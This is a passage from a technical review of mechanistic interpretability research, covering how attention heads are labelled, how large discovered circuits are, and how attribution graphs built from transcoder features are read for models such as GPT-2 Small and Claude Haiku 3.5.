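- how often its output, converted to logits, favoured an incorrect object from the prompt above all other tokens;
- how often replacing its output with the output from another prompt raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1%, a sign that the head had been working against the right answer.

Only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. Head 15.5 did so in 90% of examples and head 14.13 in 2%. Five heads favoured an incorrect object more than half the time, including head 24.5 at 66%. The group did better on the third measure, as no head worked against the right answer in more than 18% of examples.

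So the 40 heads seem to include some that fit the label closely and many that retrieve objects without reliably picking the right one. The label is wrong for many individual heads, but it could still describe the group as a whole if their errors cancel out, which these measures don't test.

A label can also fit artificial prompts almost perfectly but fit ordinary text much less well. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on general text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region.

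One puzzling example did fit. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had moved information about Zambia to the position of that "a", so the later head was again linking a country to something foreign. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A head that appears to break its label may be responding to information that earlier components have moved, which can't be seen from the tokens alone. A check based only on token positions, like the one on head 2.6, would count that as a failure.

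### Adding conditions and testing several labels

Researchers can make a label that holds only sometimes more accurate by specifying when it holds. Two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, heads 5.1 and 5.5, seemed to do the same thing. After examining the top features of head 5.1, Kissane and colleagues suspected that it works mainly when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, while head 5.5 needs only one matching token.

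They tested this on repeated random tokens. When the matching stretch grew from one token to two or more, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7. Head 5.5's was already about 0.7 with one matching token. They then took natural examples with longer matches and changed a token so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. "Induction when two or more tokens match" is therefore a much better label for head 5.1 than "induction".

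The label "S-inhibition head" may also hold only under certain conditions. Kissane and colleagues traced one path, through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. They found that in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", this path does what the label implies and reduces attention to the name after "and", which is the repeated name, John. When the first two names are swapped, the same path increases attention to the name after "and", which is now Mary. In that case, the head promotes the indirect object as well as, or instead of, inhibiting the subject. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variance in the path's attention scores over 100 prompts, so the description is incomplete even for this one path.

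The conditions under which a head behaves a certain way can be hard to guess. Luger and colleagues' line-length head attends strongly between the two parts of a year only for the years 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features suggested this cutoff, and the researchers found it by trying one year after another in the same prompt. In the small Python model, the token the head attends from isn't enough to predict its attention pattern.

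Researchers can instead allow each head to have more than one label. They can write a separate test for each possible role, run all the tests on the same sample of text, and report how much of the head's behaviour passes each one. Gould and colleagues' rules for the successor head work roughly like this. The 29% of saved loss that no rule covered directly measures how incomplete the description is.

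Such tests can find only roles that someone has already defined, and they can leave a large share of patterns unclassified. In the follow-up on the Python model, a pattern counted as classified only if one defined behaviour accounted for at least 95% of it. For two common tokens that combine a line break with indentation, about 87% of the patterns stayed unclassified. A lower threshold would have classified more of them, but the labels would have been less reliable.

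### Splitting a head's output into features

Researchers can label features instead of adding more labels to a head. Wang and colleagues had left open how the induction heads encode the position of the repeated name, and labeling features helped Kissane and colleagues with this question. They removed the features in layer 5's attention output one at a time and found three that mattered most for the right answer. All three responded to repeated tokens, depending on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after "and".

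This suggested that the model keeps track of which side of "and" the name was on, rather than how many tokens back it was. To test this without using features, the researchers patched in the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 from prompts that kept only the side of "and" the same. These prompts had different names, extra text at the beginning and extra text between the two occurrences. The patch preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against setting the same outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", about 43% remained. Other replacements left between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"), so the signal seems to work with some other connecting words.

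The same autoencoders could not describe the whole circuit, because their reconstructions were too inaccurate in layer 0 and from layer 7 onwards, where the S-inhibition heads and name movers are. Kissane and colleagues suggest that late layers may need a separate feature for each name, and that most of these features are too rare for the autoencoder to learn. Features of a head's output also can't explain why the head attends where it does, which is most of what a reader wants to know about heads such as the name movers.

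Newer methods try to include the attention itself. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes multi-token transcoders, which learn features that move from one position to another. An encoder detects a feature at the source position, a weighted mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns moves it, and a decoder writes the result at the destination. A reader can see where the information came from and what it became. But the method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain them either. Another method, Low-Rank Sparse Attention, learns new attention patterns and shares each one among a group of features.

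Luger and colleagues point out a limitation that these methods share with autoencoders trained on attention outputs. Each learned feature writes in only one direction, so a function with many possible outputs, such as copying by induction, needs many features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this particular token comes next by induction", where one head-level label would have been shorter and probably closer to the mechanism. Splitting heads in this way can separate unrelated functions, but it also breaks up functions that belong together, and someone then has to regroup the pieces.

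To explain the attention patterns, Jermyn and colleagues are experimenting with a method they call QK diagonalization. It learns one set of features for a head's queries and another for its keys, and lets each query feature interact with only one key feature. The sum of these interactions should reproduce the head's attention pattern. They describe all of this work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

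### Functions spread over several heads

The discussion so far assumes that each function belongs to an individual head, even if that head has other functions too. A function could also be divided among several heads so that none of them shows it alone, which researchers call attention superposition. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* raises the possibility that the regularities of a computation appear only after the model adds the heads' outputs together. If so, a head that looks uninterpretable could be part of a distributed computation rather than a head with several roles.

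*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* proposes a reason training might produce heads with more than one role. A head's output-value matrix treats an attended token the same way regardless of which other tokens are present. But in some patterns, what the model should copy from one token depends on another. The outputs of several heads that attend to different tokens can sum to the right result when no single head could produce it.

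Jermyn and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in an 18-layer language model. They compared ordinary multi-token transcoders with a version that limited each feature to one head's attention pattern. At the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. They also trained one autoencoder on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together. It needed roughly half as many active features as two separate autoencoders at the same accuracy, which suggests that some functions span more than one layer.

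The researchers read the first result as moderate support for superposition. Some of the difference is unsurprising, since a feature that can combine several heads has more freedom to fit the data than one limited to a single head. The rise in incoherent features is stronger evidence, because extra freedom alone wouldn't obviously make attention patterns easier to interpret.

Both results concern averages over many features, and neither shows how several heads together produce a particular behaviour. In 2026 Luger and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, still had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They had considered the heads that work together to break lines of text in Claude Haiku 3.5, but these don't count as an example because each head is interpretable on its own.

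## How large discovered circuits are and how much a person can read

Researchers must run separate experiments on each attention head to learn whether it has one role or several, so the size of a circuit largely determines whether a person can finish explaining it. Wang and colleagues labelled 26 heads. Automated methods often return much larger circuits, and the size depends on the model, the unit of analysis and a threshold the researcher chooses.

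Most of the sizes in the table below come from two papers. Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for edges in GPT-2 Small and CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for programming. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of different units in models with up to 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Task | Unit | In the circuit | In the whole model | Source |
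|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | indirect objects | heads | 26 | 144 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | Greater-Than | edges | 68 | about 32,000 | Conmy and colleagues |
| GPT-2 Small | indirect objects | edges | about 390 | about 32,000 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions, instructions only | edges | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
| CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions, worked examples | edges | 1,464 | 3,872,820 | Bhaskar and colleagues |
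| Gemma 2 2B | one prompt | heads and MLP blocks | 24 | 234 | Li and Subramani |
| Qwen3 4B | one prompt | heads and MLP blocks | 119 | 1,188 | Li and Subramani |
| Gemma 2 2B | one prompt | neurons | about 24,000 | 239,616 | Li and Subramani |
| Gemma 2 2B | average of six tasks | neurons | 2,242 | 239,616 | Li and Subramani |
| Gemma 2 2B | average of six tasks | features | 226 | 425,984 | Li and Subramani |

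Li and Subramani fixed the size of the circuits in the one-prompt rows at 10% of the units, so those sizes are not a finding. The two rows below them count only the units that appear in at least half of a task's one-prompt circuits.

### Why 99.97% sparsity can leave a thousand edges

Papers often report a circuit's sparsity, the percentage of edges that the search removed. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the same sparsity can leave circuits of very different sizes in different models. CodeLlama-13B has about 120 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small. Removing 99.97% of them leaves over a thousand in CodeLlama-13B, but would leave fewer than ten in GPT-2 Small. ACDC's Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 Small has 68 edges, and a circuit with the same sparsity in CodeLlama-13B would have about 8,000.

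Bhaskar and colleagues found their circuits with Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a mask between 0 and 1. An edge carries the activation from the original prompt when its mask is 1, the activation from the corrupted prompt when it is 0, and a mixture in between. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's while reducing the number of remaining edges towards a target. Edges whose masks fall below a cut-off are then removed.

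ACDC tests edges one at a time. On the indirect-object task, Edge Pruning found a circuit that was as faithful as ACDC's but had about 390 edges (98.8% sparsity) instead of more than 1,000 (96.8% sparsity).

CodeLlama-13B had to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues extracted one circuit from prompts that gave only an instruction and another from prompts that included three worked examples. With instructions, the circuit was right 79.25% of the time and the full model 82%. With examples, the figures were 87.25% and 89.25%. Although these gaps are small, the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on only about 90% and 91% of prompts.

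The two circuits share 653 edges. Running only these edges gave 72.5% accuracy with instructions and 68.25% with examples, so the model probably uses partly the same mechanism for both.

Bhaskar and colleagues explained one small region of the circuit. Head 8.16 attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it. Head 10.24 attends from the second operand back to the operator and reads what head 8.16 wrote there, so the two heads might compute the value of the expression together. The heads attend the same way when the first operand is a long bracketed expression, so the researchers conjectured, but did not test, that the model guesses the value of the bracket and verifies it later. They write that interpreting a circuit with more than 1,000 edges "remains difficult" and leave a complete description to future work.

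An edge count overstates how many labels someone has to write, because many edges connect the same components. But the published list can also omit edges that were included when the circuit was scored. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that most evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a component if the search selected at least one of them. In its experiments on Pythia models, this practice raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Someone who reads only the listed edges may then be studying a circuit that performs far worse than reported.

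### Components are too coarse and neurons too fine

A person who wants one account of a task needs a circuit that stays much the same from prompt to prompt. The circuit should also differ from those for unrelated tasks, because otherwise the account would explain little about this task in particular. Li and Subramani tested for both properties on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B.

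They divided each model into units in two ways. The first treats each attention head and each MLP block as a unit, which gives 234 to 1,188 units per model. The second leaves out the heads and treats each neuron in the MLP blocks as a unit, which gives 229,376 to 350,208. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%, so one prompt's circuit has 24 to 119 heads and MLP blocks, or about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons.

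The scores came from EAP-IG, one of the gradient-based methods that followed ACDC. It multiplies the difference between a unit's activations on the original and corrupted prompts by the average gradient of the answer's log-probability at several points between the two prompts.

To combine the prompts, Li and Subramani defined a task circuit $S_P$ as the set of units that appear in at least a share $P$ of the one-prompt circuits $C_i$. They then measured how much of each one-prompt circuit the task circuit covers, on average over the $n$ prompts:

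$$\text{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

With $P$ at 50%, median reuse across models and tasks was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons. So in the typical case, about 96% of the neurons that mattered most on one prompt were not in the task circuit. RelP, another method for estimating the scores, gave a similar gap (78.4% for components and 4.5% for neurons). Reuse also stayed much lower for neurons than for components when the researchers changed the 10% to anything between 1% and 30%.

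To test whether circuits are specific to their tasks, Li and Subramani set all the units in a task circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit, by only 0.7 percentage points when the units were components but by 29.4 points when they were neurons. Replacing the units with their averages gave similar results. They conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

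Some of the consistency of the component circuits is to be expected, because a circuit that includes nearly every MLP block in the model will recur on any prompt, and removing it will damage any task. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its one-prompt circuits are limited to 24 components. On addition, an average of 23.7 of those components are MLP blocks. The Llama 3.2 3B addition circuits have a higher limit and contain all 28 of the model's MLP blocks.

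The scoring method also affected which units were in a circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number in at least one of them. The component circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, while the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23.

A task's component circuit is stable across prompts, but most of an explanation of it would describe components that the model also uses for other tasks. A neuron circuit is more specific to the task, but most of the explanation would have to be redone for each new prompt. Explaining only the neurons shared across prompts makes the explanation shorter, and on most tasks these neurons do matter.

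On the indirect-object task, removing the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because attention heads do most of the computation and the neuron circuits contain no heads. But Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with sparse-autoencoder features of the residual stream, which includes the heads' output. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which means its probability fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They infer that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

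The model may still use the same algorithm for every pair of names. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-2 Small as applying one procedure to all names, and a model could carry out the same steps with a separate feature for each name, so the units would change while the algorithm stayed the same. A reader could recover that algorithm by grouping features that do the same job into supernodes, but would miss it by voting on which individual features recur.

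Features can give a reader less to examine than neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the task circuits made of features were about ten times smaller than those made of neurons, and removing either kind had similar effects. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the difference due to addition. The comparison covers only one model and six tasks, none of which requires a long answer or several steps of reasoning.

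### Short lists with unexplained contents

Li and Subramani also looked for the components of Llama 3.2 3B that belong to the circuits of all six tasks. They found only 17, but 14 of these are MLP blocks with over 8,000 neurons each. They examined the other three, which are attention heads. One attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, and the other two attend to the relevant tokens whatever the task is. They left the MLP blocks to future work, so most of the 17 components have no role label.

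Even a handful of neurons can be hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a set of test cases called *AlgZoo* in January 2026. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied closely has 432, and ARC has not fully explained it.

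ARC divided the possible inputs to the smallest network in this family, a 10-parameter network that compares two numbers, into regions where the network behaves linearly. From the weights, it calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so this approach fails for the 432-parameter network, which has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers in sequence and is right 95.3% of the time.

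ARC instead looked for groups of neurons with few connections to the rest, and worked out what five of them compute. After $t$ numbers, for example, neuron 7 is approximately

$$\max(0, x_0, \ldots, x_{t-1}) - x_{t-1},$$

the largest number so far minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves the second most recent number out of the maximum. Comparing the two shows whether that number was the largest, and a full set of such leave-one-out maxima is enough to find the second-largest number. ARC built a network by hand on this principle and reached 99% accuracy with 22 neurons.

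The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it can't be using the same design throughout. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its handmade one. The formulas for the first five are also approximations, and their errors are more significant for more complex neurons.

ARC sets a much stricter standard than most circuit researchers. It wants an explanation to let someone estimate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as well as they could by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of computation. By the looser standard of labelling each neuron's role, five of the 16 neurons are already explained. *AlgZoo* is therefore good evidence that a network with few units can still be hard to understand completely, but weak evidence against labelling parts of a circuit.

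No later report of a full explanation of the 432-parameter network has turned up. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that beats random testing on wide MLPs, but those networks have random, untrained weights, so they contain no learned algorithm to explain.

### Whether people can predict a model from its circuit

The obvious way to test whether people can read a circuit is to show it to them, ask them to predict the model's answers to new prompts, and compare their accuracy with that of people who have not seen the circuit. Searches of the preprint literature found no study that does this. Claims that a circuit is "human-understandable" therefore rest mainly on the judgement of the researchers who explained it, who had already spent a long time studying the model.

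Studies of other kinds of explanation give some idea of what to expect. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 1,250 participants tried to predict the behaviour of algorithms. When an algorithm met three conditions, including compactness, 61% of participants formed a largely or completely correct idea of what it was doing, compared with less than 1% otherwise. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of compactness from that of the other two conditions. People with a completely correct idea made 97.5% of their predictions correctly, so they rarely had trouble applying it. Many participants also predicted well with a partly or entirely wrong idea, so a circuit study would have to ask people for their explanation as well as their predictions.

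*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a study of image classifiers, has a design that would suit studies of circuits. During a short training phase, one group saw explanations, another saw none, and a third saw uninformative ones, to control for the effect of having something extra to look at. All three then predicted the classifier's output on new images. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so participants couldn't do well just by recognising what was in the picture.

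Some researchers replace the human participants with a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without them, then measures the difference in how accurately they predict the outputs of the model under study. This is cheaper than a human study, and the paper cites earlier work in which such scores correlated with human ratings. But it is a poor test of whether people can read a circuit, since a model can process a list of 1,000 edges that a person would never finish reading.

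Human evaluations closer to circuits have not tested whether people can follow a circuit. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating models, annotators compared images from before and after interventions without knowing how the researchers had chosen the interventions. In one experiment, interventions chosen from the circuit graph produced the requested colour in 82.1% of cases, against 76.7% for interventions chosen from features that were merely active together. The annotators never saw the graph, so the result is evidence only about its accuracy.

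### Choosing a threshold when readability matters

Without user studies, nobody can give a maximum number of edges for a readable circuit, but a researcher can measure how much faithfulness is lost as a circuit shrinks. The circuit discovery competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) required entrants to submit circuits of nine sizes for each model and task, from 0.1% to 50% of the graph. Plotting faithfulness against size shows where faithfulness begins to fall quickly. The smallest circuit before that point is a sensible one to label, provided that the faithfulness test runs only the edges in that circuit.

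A single search at that size may still return some arbitrary edges. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from 12 random starting points, the circuits were about equally faithful, but any two usually had an overlap of only 0.5 to 0.7. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select. When it tested ACDC on a copying task with five different samples of vocabulary, the edges shared by most samples recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in four of its five models. Repeated searches can therefore shorten the list with little loss of performance, at least on simple tasks.

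Pruning a circuit further, until it fits on a page, can make it agree with the full model much less often. Bhaskar and colleagues found their usual circuits too large to print and drew only very sparse ones. In one task, GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "So Evan is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. The circuit drawn for this task, at 99.79% sparsity, has roughly 70 edges, but it gave the same answer as the full model on only 64% of prompts, so an algorithm derived from the diagram would explain a circuit that often disagrees with GPT-2 Small.

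Requiring units to recur on more prompts also shortens the list, but it removes units that vary with the prompt's content. When Li and Subramani raised the requirement from 50% to 75% of prompts, their neuron circuits shrank to between a tenth and a fifth of their original size. On the indirect-object task, even the 50% requirement excluded the features that select the name.

Pruning also tends to remove backup components, because deleting them makes no difference while the main ones work. Bhaskar and colleagues found that some edges mattered slightly in the circuit but not at all in the full model, possibly because the backups had been pruned. They advise checking any conclusion drawn from a circuit against the full model. To keep the account readable, a researcher could draw only the small circuit but test the role assigned to each component in the full model, where the pruned backups can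 still take over.

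## Reading graphs made of features and neurons

The features that select a name or a city differ from prompt to prompt, so a list of units that recur across prompts leaves them out. An attribution graph can include them because it covers only one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features that are active on that prompt, and its edges are their estimated effects on one another. A person then groups nodes with similar roles into supernodes. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude Haiku 3.5.

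### Building the graph

The method starts by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the substitute for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k\to\ell} a^{k},$$

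where $W^{k\to\ell}$ contains the directions in which the features of layer $k$ write at layer $\ell$. Training brings $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ close to the real MLP output while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 has 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues call the model with these substitutes the replacement model. It is too inaccurate to stand in for the original. In an 18-layer research model, its most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the test prompts. The researchers therefore correct it separately for each prompt by adding error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder missed, and by holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. The corrected version reproduces the original's output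 on that prompt exactly, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that both models compute the answer in the same way.

Fixing these values also makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is its effect on the input of $t$ per unit of activation, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens and for likely output tokens. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends without an explanation.

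A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. With the results in a matrix $M$, the influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I-M)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges, but the graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

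Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the default node threshold left 55 nodes, and a threshold of 95% left 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the nodes' input comes from features and tokens instead of errors, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

### From nodes to Dallas, Texas, Austin

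Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out which.

Each node starts out as an unlabeled feature at one token position. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and checks which output tokens it directly promotes or suppresses. Features in early layers often respond to particular words, and those in late layers often promote particular words. Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract, so the researcher may also look at what they connect to.

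Lindsey and colleagues then grouped the features by their role on this prompt. One of the Texas features, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. Law is irrelevant to the question, but Texas isn't, so the feature fits with the other Texas features. Once they had labelled enough groups, they could summarise the graph as follows:

- The "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group.
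- The "capital" group activates a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals.
- The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promote "Austin", both directly and through a "say Austin" group.
- A direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" bypasses Texas.

So the graph contains both the two-step route and a shortcut. Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues also tested the groups in Claude Haiku 3.5 itself. They had settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals.

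They also built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found a group of California features where the Texas features had been. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would give no reason to expect Sacramento. Other substitutions also worked, though features for places other than US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

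Some of the other measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The interventions fix the MLP outputs, up to a chosen layer, at values calculated in advance. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on another has to agree with the graph. If the "Texas" features are in the range, seeing them drop when "Dallas" is suppressed confirms very little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the arrows than for their strength.

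Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more broadly on 20 prompts by ablating every feature and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same change to the corrected replacement model and the original model. The two responded similarly one layer later, but their responses diverged over further layers, so a long chain of arrows needs more checking than a single arrow.

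### What the grouping adds

The pruned graph represents "Texas" with several features rather than a single node. A person has judged that these features do the same job, and that judgement depends on the question. In an acronym prompt containing the word "Digital", three features respond to that word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. They tried to automate such groupings, for instance by clustering features that write in similar directions, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Later tools that group nodes automatically include ADAG, a pipeline for describing attribution graphs.

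Groups can also represent something more general than any single feature. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "during" and found that no feature was active on all of them. "Say 'during'" is a reasonable description of a step in the computation, but it exists only as a supernode whose features differ between prompts. Someone comparing graphs for several prompts therefore has to match the groups by hand.

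The final diagram also omits some of the graph's nodes. The Dallas graph contains a late feature that lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident. Other nodes have necessary but obvious roles, such as representing that an addition prompt involves numbers. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit such nodes. The completeness scores describe the pruned graph, not the few boxes that readers usually see.

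The labels can be wrong too. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they labeled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They noticed the error because they could run the model on every pair of numbers below 100, but no such complete test exists for most features.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example where the usual evidence didn't reveal the difference between two features. Both had top examples about the colour green, promoted green-related tokens, and were active on the prompt "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature was connected to later features about hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed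 the answer to the code for blue.

They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, each with only one feature that affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to identify that feature. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the top examples, and 0.355 when it also saw the promoted tokens and the later features that each candidate connects to. This improvement suggests that someone labelling a feature should consider what it affects as well as what activates it. The scores don't mean that most labels are little better than guesses, because the researchers chose the groups to be hard.

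### Hours per prompt and the share that works

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has a clear overall picture within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. They say the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Both figures are informal estimates by the people who developed the method. The times apply to prompts where the method worked. If the failures took just as long, someone would spend four to eight hours reading graphs for each prompt they could explain. This doesn't include training the transcoder, which is done once for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take roughly 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI training.

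Another figure is about two hours per prompt for an experienced user. It appears in a post on the forum LessWrong that accompanied *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which proposes a way to group features automatically. The post attributes the figure to a YouTube podcast by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and attribution graphs. This is probably one of the two videos in Neuronpedia's series *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*. Anthropic researchers worked with Neuronpedia on the project that includes the series, so the figure may not be independent of Lindsey and colleagues' estimate.

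Making the graphs is much faster than reading them. When Anthropic released its tools for use on open models, it included graphs that it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for interesting circuits in them.

### A failed attempt on GPT-2 Small

In another LessWrong post, a researcher who gives his name as David reports trying to explain individual predictions of GPT-2 Small with graphs of features from ordinary sparse autoencoders. His standard was that someone could read a graph as pseudocode, an informal version of a computer program.

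He reproduced a 2024 algorithm that scores each feature by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss. It keeps the highest-scoring features after each attention layer, MLP block and addition to the residual stream. It also uses gradients to compute the edges, which estimate how much one feature contributes to the loss by affecting another. Because a feature can act through several routes, the algorithm subtracts effects it would otherwise count twice.

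David tested the graphs on five prompts. He argued that if the last node before the output doesn't make sense, nothing further back can explain the prediction, so he began with the highest-scoring feature at the end of each graph.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Small's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | closing parenthesis, 82% | closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
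| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | Jordan, 81% | surnames of various Michaels |
| Make America Great | Again, 95% | capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | question, 6% | "question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | hello, 9% | computer code |

He counted only the parenthesis and "question" features as matching the prediction. Counting the surname features too would be reasonable, but it wouldn't help with the larger problem further back in the graphs. The strongest edges into the two features he accepted came from two features with no clear meaning and one that promoted casual exclamations. The exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones appeared in both graphs. Nobody could use these features to explain why the model wrote a closing parenthesis in one case and "question" in the other.

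David concluded that features which approximate the model at only one point can't be combined into a full explanation, and that features spanning several layers are probably necessary. Ameisen and colleagues' comparisons give this some support. In one of their examples, single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which cross-layer transcoders reduced to features in the first layer. For another prompt, 61% of the input tokens' influence on the output passed entirely through features in the cross-layer graph, compared with 37% in the single-layer graph.

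But other differences could explain the failure. David judged features one at a time, whereas Ameisen and colleagues think that a single feature is often only part of a step and needs grouping with others. He also studied a much smaller model, used only five prompts, and did not try a cross-layer transcoder on them. Merging layers can also hide interactions between features. The chain of Copenhagen features interacted with features for Denmark, and the cross-layer graph omits that interaction even if the original model relies on it.

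David also credits Anthropic with finding the full algorithm that Claude uses for two-digit addition, which seems too generous. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path handles the last digit and others handle the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

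### Tracing why a head attends where it does

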